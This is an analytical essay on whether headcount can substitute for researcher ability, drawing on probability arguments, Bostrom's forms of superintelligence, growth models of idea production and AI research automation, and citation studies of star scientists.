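# Whether smarter researchers reach ideas that many ordinary researchers cannot

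## What would it mean for an idea to be out of reach of ordinary researchers?

How fast a field finds new ideas depends on how many researchers work in it and how able they are. People have long disagreed about how far numbers can make up for ability. Some hold that enough competent researchers will eventually find whatever a brilliant one would have found. Others think there are ideas that only abler researchers can have, so hiring more ordinary ones brings those ideas no closer. The disagreement is about deep ideas, such as an algorithm that makes a whole class of problems solvable for the first time. Nobody doubts that more researchers get through routine work faster.

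*Headcount* is the number of researchers, human or AI, working on a problem at once. *Research quality* is how likely a researcher is to find a valuable idea, given the same time and resources as other researchers.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo expect deep breakthroughs to come from teams of AI agents that think differently from one another, rather than from a single superintelligent agent. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it likely, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that no group of ordinary humans, however large, could solve certain problems.

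The same disagreement appears in debates about how to fund university research groups. *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources* (2010) describes the view that individual calibre drives research, so a group's strength is the sum of its members' calibre and a group of ten publishes about twice as many papers as a group of five. On the rival view, strength per member rises with group size up to a point, after which the rise slows because nobody can keep up two-way contact with everyone in a large team. But counts of papers, students and grant income can't show whether there is any paper that only an exceptional person could have written.

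AI makes this a practical choice, because a lab with a given amount of computing power can run many copies of a modest model or fewer copies of a stronger one. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures the amount of labour, not its quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents as equal to a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

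There is little direct evidence so far on how much adding more AI agents helps. *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI agents, compared a team of agents with a single agent running the same model. For every five experiments proposed, the team produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52, so the result is consistent with either no gain or a large one. The two smaller models gained most from teamwork, while Claude Opus 5.5 did as well alone as in a team.

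Forecasts of AI progress also depend on whether some ideas come only to better minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that cognitive effort by AI researchers can simply replace human research effort. If some ideas do require better minds, such a forecast could be too fast for many mediocre AI researchers and too slow for a few superb ones. The same uncertainty affects models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. These include Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which emphasizes the feedback loop, and models from the research institute Epoch AI, which emphasize how well research inputs work in parallel.

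### Slow, never in practice, or impossible

"Out of reach" can mean that ordinary researchers would take longer to find an idea, that they would never find it in any realistic time, or that they could not find it at all. People on both sides switch between these meanings, and distinguishing them resolves much of the disagreement.

One formula covers all of them. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

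1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a brilliant researcher solves the problem half the time, ordinary researchers need enough independent attempts to have the same chance that at least one succeeds. When each attempt has a small probability p of success, this takes about 0.693/p attempts (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is about 693,000 attempts if p is one in a million and 693 billion if p is one in a trillion, while no number of attempts is enough if p is zero.

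Attempts take time, so it helps to convert the number of attempts into years. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 1,000 people who each make 50 serious attempts a year, and a lab has a million AI agents that each make 1,000 a year.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | 1,000 people | 1 million AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 14 years | under a day |
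| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 14,000 years | 8 months |
| 1 in a trillion | 693 billion | 14 million years | 690 years |
| 0 | no number suffices | never | never |

In the one-in-a-billion row, the idea is out of the human field's reach for any purpose a funder cares about, but the AI lab could reach it this year, although nobody in the table has become any smarter. So "never in practice" depends on how many attempts somebody can make as well as on the idea. This is probably the best argument for headcount when AI labour is cheap, provided the AI agents have the same p as the people and their attempts are independent.

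The formula also shows that how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth depends on the problem. Our brilliant researcher is worth about two of them on a problem that an ordinary researcher solves 30% of the time, but hundreds of thousands on the one-in-a-million problem.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a paper on AI-generated product ideas, models the search for ideas as random draws from a distribution of quality. The best idea in a batch then improves with the number of draws, their average quality and their variance. In this model, p is the share of the distribution above the quality a problem requires, and small differences between researchers can change p by a large factor when that quality is far above average. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and an abler researcher's curve sits one standard deviation higher than an ordinary one's. The abler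 researcher then succeeds about seven times as often on a problem that requires an idea two standard deviations above the ordinary average, and about 290 times as often on one that requires an idea six above.

That growing advantage depends on the bell curve. Under a power law, where extreme values are much more common, a researcher whose ideas are all twice as valuable keeps the same proportional advantage however hard the problem gets. Treating one able researcher as worth a fixed number of ordinary ones therefore makes sense under a power law but fails badly under a bell curve. It isn't obvious which distribution describes research. Variance also matters, since a group of weaker but more varied researchers may have more of its ideas in the far tail than a group of stronger ones who all think alike.

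The probability p is hardly ever exactly zero for something that people can write down. Random typing has a nonzero chance, about one in 10¹⁶⁹⁹, of producing a given proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols. Bostrom makes a related point in a note: an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could carry out any computation by hand, step by step, yet a typical person of below-average ability will not independently develop general relativity. Strict impossibility must therefore involve something other than producing the right symbols. One candidate is what philosophers call *cognitive closure*, the condition of a mind that cannot form the concepts needed to solve some problem, however long it tries. Short of that, the dispute is over ideas with a tiny but positive p.

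All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and there are reasons to doubt that. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, and the hundredth person to try the obvious approach adds nothing. AI models may be even less independent. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study of leading models from four providers in which the errors of any two models in chemistry and physics had a correlation above 0.8, which the study attributed to shared training data. Errors on questions differ from failures to have an idea, but those failures may be correlated too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model's training has left it with a blind spot for some idea. Every copy would share the blind spot, so even a trillion copies would have at most a 10% chance of reaching the idea.

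Dependence between attempts can also help, because researchers build on each other's partial results, while the formula treats each attempt as a fresh start. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of DNA, where Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints that James Watson and Francis Crick, with different theoretical tools, turned into the double helix. A group can then reach an idea for which each member alone had a very low p. So the formula can err in either direction, and the size of the error is an empirical question.

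### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It explicitly excludes the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because the community is not an intellect and nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, one of which covers groups.

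A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. It does best on problems that can be split into parts that people can work on in parallel and check separately.

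What Bostrom calls a *quality superintelligence* thinks no more slowly than a person does, but is "vastly qualitatively smarter". He puts it at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

In the formula, a collective raises n and a quality superintelligence raises p. Speed also raises n, and it lets a mind finish a long chain of steps that must be done in order. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching at the same time would find it only a bit faster than one person.

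Bostrom illustrates the power of a large collective with an imagined planet called MegaEarth, which has a million times the Earth's population. If someone of the calibre of Newton or Einstein comes along once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Part of the collective's power therefore comes from the quality of individuals, since people vary and a larger population contains more exceptional ones. Copies of one AI model don't vary in that way. A million copies would have no weak members to lower the average, but they would include a researcher of Einstein's calibre only if the model were already that capable.

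He begins his case for quality with literature, asking whether an office building full of hacks could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone. He then suggests that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that a loose collective never could. These problems would have many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone could verify independently, and solving them might require new ways of representing things that are "too deep or too complicated" for present-day humans.

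Bostrom's comparison with animals is the stronger part of his argument. Even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many highly developed abilities that chimpanzees lack after intense training, so neither the number of minds nor their speed explains the whole gap. But the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is far wider than the gap between an ordinary researcher and a great one, and it would be a mistake to infer the second from the first. The novel is a weaker example because it has no correct answer that a crowd could converge on. Bostrom himself hedges his claims about scientific breakthroughs with "might" and "perhaps".

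He also allows that a collective may be able to build a smarter mind to solve a problem it can't solve directly. He calls this *indirect reach*, and says it is equal for all three forms, since each could in time develop the technology to create the others. An idea that no crowd of human researchers would ever have might still be within their indirect reach, through AI.

### Finding, recognising and understanding

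So far, "reaching" an idea has meant finding it, in the sense of coming up with it. Recognising a good idea among bad ones is a separate ability. So is understanding an idea, which means following an explanation of why it works and being able to use it.

Finding a solution can be much harder than recognising one. Few people can see at a glance which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A *verifier* is a procedure that reliably checks whether a proposed solution is correct. Where one exists, a crowd of poor guessers can do well. Mathematics has an especially good verifier in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

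Without a verifier, the formula overstates how well a crowd of ordinary researchers would do, because it counts a success as soon as one attempt works, whether or not anybody notices. If p is one in a million, a million attempts produce one good idea on average. A judge who wrongly passes only one bad idea in a thousand will pass about a thousand bad ideas along with it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* assumes that low-quality ideas do no harm because people can always discard them, but that is true only if people can tell which ideas are bad. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

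One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion argued that science is held back because scientific activity grows with the number of scientists, but the community's capacity to notice and spread good work does not. By his count from four lists of significant advances, output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. His count is consistent with both explanations.

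Understanding is usually the easiest of the three. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first thoughts on gravity to general relativity, and physics students now learn the theory in a single course. So the fact that ordinary researchers can follow an idea is very weak evidence that they would have found it. But understanding can also be harder than checking, since someone may have good reason to accept a proof that Lean has checked without being able to say why the theorem is true.

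## How do growth models count researchers, and where does ability enter?

Growth economists often use a formula called the *idea production function* to relate research effort to new ideas. AI forecasters have borrowed it to estimate how fast AI could improve itself. The formula has a term for the amount of research labour but no separate term for ability, so anyone who uses it has to decide how many ordinary researchers an able one counts as.

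The usual version goes back to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) and Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from how productive the economy is, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas add to it. S is the research input. The constant θ is the general productivity of research, and in practice it includes whatever the other terms leave out. The exponent λ is the *parallelisation penalty*. When λ is below 1, doubling S less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of the added researchers duplicate other people's work or wait for it. The exponent φ is positive if earlier ideas make research easier, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first and have only harder ones left.

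Romer set both exponents to 1, so doubling research labour would permanently double the growth rate of ideas. This fits the record badly. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) notes that US spending on products such as software and R&D has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. Jones let φ be less than 1, so ideas keep growing at a steady rate only if the research input also keeps growing. The long-run growth rate of A is then λ/(1 − φ) times that of S.

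Romer measured S in human capital, so a trained researcher counts for more than an untrained one, while Jones counted people. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, lists R&D spending and the number of full-time researchers as typical measures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the wage of college-educated men to get an "effective number of researchers", so a scientist who earns three times that wage counts as three people. *Effective research labour* is the general name for headcount adjusted for ability, where one able researcher counts as several ordinary ones. Wages are a poor guide to ability if a researcher's best ideas mostly benefit people other than the employer.

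In this formula, a small S delays progress but never blocks it, because A eventually passes any level if researchers keep working. The formula therefore assumes that there are no ideas ordinary researchers could never find, so growth models can't settle whether such ideas exist. They do show how much the results depend on the way ability enters.

### Inside or outside the exponent

Suppose λ = 0.5 and every researcher becomes ten times as able. If ability is part of S, progress speeds up by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, the same as with ten times as many researchers. If ability instead multiplies the whole expression, progress speeds up tenfold, which would take a hundred times as many ordinary researchers to match.

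The gap between the two treatments widens quickly as λ falls:

| λ | Speed-up if tenfold ability is inside S | Speed-up if it multiplies everything | Headcount needed to match the tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 10 times | 316 times |
| 0.14 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 14 million times |

The last two values of λ come from *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation. One of its calculations for software research implies 0.4 and another uses 0.14, with research spending as the input. Nobody has measured λ well. *GATE* explains that the most reliable estimates are of overall returns, λ/(1 − φ) in the notation used here, and takes a value of about 1.25 for software from studies of areas such as computer vision and computer chess. But this value doesn't determine λ, since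 λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.68 and λ = 0.8 with φ = 0.36 both give 1.25. *Estimating Idea Production* cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which suggests that λ is well below 1 but doesn't establish its exact value.

Whether ability belongs inside or outside the exponent depends on what able researchers do better. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) describe a small mathematical model of a community of N researchers, who each act at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Each researcher's knowledge is represented by a whole number. When researchers act, they either innovate, which adds one to their number, or assimilate, which means copying the knowledge of someone who knows more.

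In the case most favourable to the community, everyone can see who is ahead, so the leaders innovate and the rest catch up. With N researchers, the frontier then advances by about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time, or about 8 steps for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000. A hundredfold increase in headcount therefore makes progress ten times as fast, the same as with λ = 0.5.

The square root comes from the time researchers spend catching up. Just after an advance, only one researcher knows the newest idea, and the frontier can't move again until someone who knows it acts. Each action by anyone else brings one more person up to the frontier. In a community of N researchers, the chance that the frontier hasn't moved after n actions is roughly e^(−n²/2N), so the next advance takes a number of actions proportional to √N. The community performs N actions per unit of time, so its rate of advance is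 also proportional to √N. In a community of 10,000, fewer than one action in a hundred is an innovation.

All the researchers in this model act at the same rate. If they all became ten times as fast at both innovating and learning from others, the whole process would run ten times as fast, so ability would multiply the whole expression. If they became ten times as fast only at innovating, the model would give about √(20N/π) steps, or 3.2 times the original speed. Ability would then be inside the square root, so the increase would help no more than having ten times as many researchers. A researcher who is also quick to absorb other people's results is therefore worth more than one who is only quick at producing new ones. Ability here means speed, and no researcher in the model gets ideas that the others wouldn't.

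Nunn and colleagues also analyze the opposite extreme, where nobody knows who is ahead and researchers copy a colleague picked at random. The speed then stays below a fixed limit however large the community gets. Even with the best split between innovating and copying, their formula gives a limit of about 1.44 steps per unit of time, compared with 1 for a researcher who works alone and only innovates. Any other way of sharing information in this kind of model has a best speed between the two extremes. How much adding researchers helps therefore depends a lot on whether they can find out what the best of them already know.

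### When research productivity seems to fall

Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of research input. Its decline over the past century is the main evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but a drop in the average researcher's ability could also cause such a decline.

In two well-known models, the whole decline comes from ideas. In Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), research consists of random draws from a distribution of possible techniques, and a draw matters only if it beats the best technique so far. If the distribution stays the same, the chance that the next draw sets a record after K draws is 1/(K + 1). A researcher in a field with a million past draws is thus about a thousand times less likely to set a record with one draw than a researcher in a field with a thousand, even if the two are equally able. If the number of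 researchers grows exponentially, the field as a whole can still produce records at a constant rate.

Kortum needs a power law for steady growth, because under a distribution with a thinner tail the best of K draws improves too slowly. Charles Jones shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that a thin-tailed distribution can also produce steady growth if ideas are combinations of existing ingredients. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and 30 allow about a billion. The best of K draws from a thin-tailed distribution grows only with the logarithm of K, but the number of combinations grows fast enough to make up for this. Steady growth still requires a growing number of researchers, so output per researcher falls in this model too, even though nobody's ability changes.

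Neither model focuses on differences between researchers, but both can be used to ask how many ordinary researchers an able one is worth. Suppose an able researcher's draws are all twice as good. Under Kortum's power law, that researcher is worth the same number of ordinary ones however hard the problem is. Under an exponential distribution, the number rises with difficulty. If an ordinary draw succeeds one time in a million, the abler researcher's succeeds one time in a thousand, so that researcher is worth a thousand ordinary ones. If an ordinary draw succeeds one time in a trillion, the abler researcher is worth a million. The number can also be fixed under an exponential distribution, if ability adds a constant amount to every draw instead of doubling it. So the same growth model can imply that headcount is a good or a poor substitute for ability, depending on an assumption about ability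 that growth data don't test.

Ekerdt and Wu examine the other explanation, that the average ability of researchers has fallen. In their model, people differ in ability and choose between research and other work, and the research input is the sum of researchers' abilities. The share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already in it, those who joined as it expanded would have lowered the average. If headcount quadruples while average ability halves, for example, effective research labour only doubles. An economist who measures research input by headcount will then mistake the effect of lower average ability for ideas becoming harder to find.

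Ekerdt and Wu estimate researchers' ability mainly from earnings. Researchers' pay has become more spread out since 1960, which is consistent with the profession taking in people with a wider range of ability. Researchers who leave for other work also earn less before leaving than those who stay, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average researcher. From this evidence, they estimate that average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Their July 2026 appendix updates the estimate to a 52.6% fall between 1960 and 2021. Most of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. Selection between research and other graduate jobs has, if anything, raised average ability slightly.

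That the average researcher's ability has halved is a big claim to rest on pay, and the estimate also assumes that the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. Patents offer some independent support. In the appendix, inventors who first received a patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations to their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience could explain part of this, especially if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute. Test scores also support the claim. Scientists and engineers in a later US cohort had lower and more varied scores than those in an earlier one, while other workers showed no such change.

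If the estimate is right, part of the fall in research productivity is temporary and will end once the share of people in research stops rising. Ideas would also have been getting harder to find at a slower rate than earlier studies estimated. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds half a percentage point a year in Jones's 1995 model.

The average can fall while the best researchers remain as good as ever. If a field of 100 people, ten of whom can find deep ideas, grows to 1,000 by hiring people who can't, deep ideas per researcher fall by 90%, even though the original ten find as many as before. Ekerdt and Wu's formula adjusts the headcount for ability, but it can't represent this case because it counts each added researcher as some fraction of an able one, which assumes that enough weaker researchers add up to a strong one.

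### AI researchers as copies

AI labour can expand much faster than any human profession. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Growth this fast makes it very important whether forecasters treat better AI as more researchers or as more capable ones.

Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion starts with a toy model in which all AI researchers are equally productive and never get better. Progress only reduces the computing power each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes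 only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between these outcomes is a factor of two, at which the doubling of the workforce exactly offsets the added difficulty.

Outside the toy model, the report expresses the same contest as r, the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For computer vision, the report cites a median estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed.

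Better AI does enter here, but only as an equivalent number of copies. A gain in capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Forethought treats weaker AI the same way. The first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second from a human expert, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts. This is reasonable as long as the extra thinking produces the expert's result. But if a new model has ideas that no number of copies of the old one would reach, no number of doublings describes the improvement. The report says that new capabilities have mattered much more than pure efficiency gains, so the toy model may best fit the less important part of progress.

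Forethought acknowledges a related weakness in the estimate for computer vision, which measures research effort by the number of researchers even though their average quality may have changed. If the field's growth drew in weaker people, effective labour grew more slowly than headcount and the true r is higher than 1.4. If high salaries attracted more able people, the true r is lower. Ekerdt and Wu's figures cover the whole US research workforce, so they don't show which happened in computer vision.

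*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that Forethought combines. Efficiency gains work like population growth because they add automated researchers. Capability gains raise the limit on what automated research can achieve but add no labour. If capability stalls, the tasks that only humans can do hold progress back. If efficiency stalls, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed population can't keep ideas growing exponentially. That second result depends on not counting a smarter researcher as several people. Forethought does count them that way, so in its accounting capability gains alone could keep effective labour growing.

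Another objection is that running more copies at once can't speed up progress without limit. The model sets no such limit. Even with λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more would speed it up further. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the cycle. A lab can't avoid this by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

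He therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, which is the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the labour or the capacity to use it in parallel. If that capacity grows at least as fast as the labour, the standard results hold. If it grows more slowly than the labour but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without causing runaway acceleration.

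Trammell doesn't estimate the ceiling or how fast it rises, and says that researchers have barely studied the question. AIs doing research could start with a large advantage, because new copies begin with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He suggests finding the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The ceiling is distinct from a shortage of computing power for experiments, and from the bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model of what AI can do for a field, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025).

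The limit on how many researchers a lab can use makes their ability more valuable. Past that limit, another million AI copies add nothing, but a more able researcher might need three rounds of testing where an ordinary one needs ten. Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, and he lists smarter AI as a separate way for automation to speed up research.

### The case for counting everyone alike

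Treating research labour as uniform makes it measurable. Governments and companies have decades of figures on researchers and spending, but nobody has a comparable series for talent. If average ability stays constant, the missing data doesn't change estimates of the returns to extra research, because θ absorbs ability. Forethought argues that its formula is probably good enough to work with, but grants that a mistake in it could overturn the whole analysis.

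Quality can also arguably be converted into quantity, at least for AI. Recent models often do better when they have more computing power to think with, and developers can use savings in training costs to train a larger, more capable model instead of a cheaper one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quantifies this conversion as the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in AI capability. Under its assumptions, Anthropic would reach self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%. This measure doesn't separate working faster from having better ideas. Other work keeps part of that distinction. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, has a separate term for *research taste*, which is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in interpreting results.

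The exchange rate needn't be constant, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that it is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. It may also vary from problem to problem. If a lab found that a new model was worth 15% more labour on its average task, it could use that figure to plan next month's work. But the figure would be a poor guide to the new model's value on a rare problem that the older model almost never solves.

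## What do star scientists contribute that others do not?

Growth models have to assume how many ordinary researchers an able one is worth. Scientists' publication records offer some evidence on this, and they show that scientific output is very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted papers by physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two and one with ten. This pattern, known as *Lotka's law*, holds in many disciplines, although the exponent varies. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) note in *How stars matter* that 6% of the physicists Lotka counted had produced more than half of the papers.

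*Price's law*, proposed by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, is a bolder and less reliable rule. It attributes half of a field's papers to the square root of its number of authors, which is 10 people out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. If that were right, a field that grew a hundredfold would have only ten times as many highly productive people.

Fairly modest differences between people can produce very unequal output. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that publications and patents at two American laboratories followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve, according to a literature review on the blog Nintil. Such distributions arise when many factors multiply. Shockley listed eight things a scientist must do well to publish, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it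 up. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 25 times as much, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

Paper counts are a poor measure of ideas, and heads of large laboratories put their names on work their staff did. But highly cited papers are even more concentrated among a few scientists than papers overall. Of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, 1% published every year. By a count that Nintil cites, this 1% accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

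### Newton or Ortega

A few scientists produce much more than the rest, but this doesn't show whether they depend on the rest. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and the *Newton hypothesis* is that science advances through a small elite whose members build on one another's work. The rival *Ortega hypothesis* is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre people.

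The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested these views in 1972 by looking at whose work physicists used. They took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up the authors in its references. According to Nintil, physicists with at least one award made up 26% of the profession but received 70% of the citations, about 6.6 times as many per person as other physicists. Papers with little impact also relied heavily on work by elite physicists.

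The Coles also suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. They accepted that 15 to 20% of the work behind important papers came from outside the elite, but argued that plenty of other people could have done it. A theorist like Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed the existence of quarks, would have been much harder to replace. That may be true, but their data don't show it. A reference is evidence that somebody used a result, but not of who else would have found it.

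One of the Coles later dropped the suggestion. Between 1963 and 1975, the hiring of assistant professors in physics rose and then fell. If good physicists were a small fixed group, the share of recruits who did influential work should have fallen when departments hired more people. In a 1985 study, Cole and Meyer found that this share barely changed, so the number of good physicists increased roughly in proportion to the number of recruits, contrary to Price's law. Among those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years, while 25% received five or more in at least one of the four periods examined. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that researchers' average ability has halved concerns a much longer expansion across the whole economy, so both findings could be right.

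Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the Coles' test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. In every broad field, highly cited papers drew a larger share of their references from the top 1% of earlier papers than less cited papers did. The gap was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical sciences, which here include mathematics and computer science. To check whether authors were just citing famous papers, Bornmann and colleagues reran the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too recent to have become famous, and the results hardly changed.

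They take this as support for Newton. But the same pattern could also appear if every researcher were equally able, because papers in a busy subfield attract many citations and refer to other papers in that subfield, which are also highly cited. Bornmann and colleagues also found that top papers drew a notable share of their references from middling work, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it.

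### Talent multiplied by luck

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate ability from luck in the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. Their main finding was that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

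Sinatra and colleagues tested whether this *random-impact rule* means that success is pure luck. They began with a model in which every paper's impact is a random draw from the same distribution for all scientists, who differ only in how many papers they write. The model wrongly predicted how the impact of a scientist's best paper rises with the number of papers, and it couldn't explain why scientists with very big hits also tend to have well-cited ordinary papers.

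Their second model gives each scientist a fixed personal factor, Q:

c = Q · p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives and p is luck, which has the same distribution for everyone. To estimate Q, they average the logarithm of c over many of a scientist's papers, so that good and bad luck cancel out. They then subtract μ, the average of log p, which is 0.92 in their data:

Q = e^(average of log c − μ)

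Taking logarithms stops a single hit from dominating. Suppose one scientist has four papers with 5, 10, 20 and 40 citations, and another has three papers with 2 citations each and one with 2,000. The second has 27 times as many citations but a Q of only about 4.5, compared with about 5.6 for the first. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the model to other fields, such as film and music, and finds that one-hit wonders typically have a low Q.

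For most papers luck matters more than Q. In the fitted model, differences in Q account for only about 18% of the variation in log citations between papers. But Q matters a great deal for rare successes. Sinatra and colleagues compare scientists with a Q of 1.2 and a Q of 10, and their estimates imply the following chances that a single paper reaches a given number of citations:

| Citations in ten years | Chance per paper if Q = 1.2 | Chance per paper if Q = 10 | Low-Q papers needed to match one high-Q paper |
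|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 2.3 | 50 |
| 200 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 64 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 15,000 | 76,000 |

The last column rises steeply because log citations follow a bell curve in this model. The bottom row is the least reliable because it extrapolates far beyond most of the data, and a thicker tail would narrow the gap. Citations also measure use, so a useful laboratory method can be cited more than a deep theorem.

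Q is also stable over a scientist's career. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of their careers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking scientists by Q also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

It is much less clear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues checked whether career length, decade or the influence of coauthors could explain it, and found that none did. They leave open whether it depends on education, institution, gender or the size of a scientist's research community. A physicist who spends a whole career in a popular subfield at a rich university could have a high and stable Q without being unusually able. The main sample also excludes everyone who quit early.

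Other models fit some of the same facts. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) models scientists who pick a few papers at random to cite and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations attract more. The original version conflicts with the data, but a revised version can produce scientists with many high-impact papers even though all the scientists in it are equally talented. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) keeps individual differences but lets a person's level rise for part of a career, which weakens the idea of a fixed Q.

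### How much of it is fame?

Famous scientists can get more credit and money than unknown ones would for the same work. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the *Matthew effect* in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. If the effect is strong, one early stroke of luck could bring a scientist enough further credit and money to build a career that looks like the result of talent.

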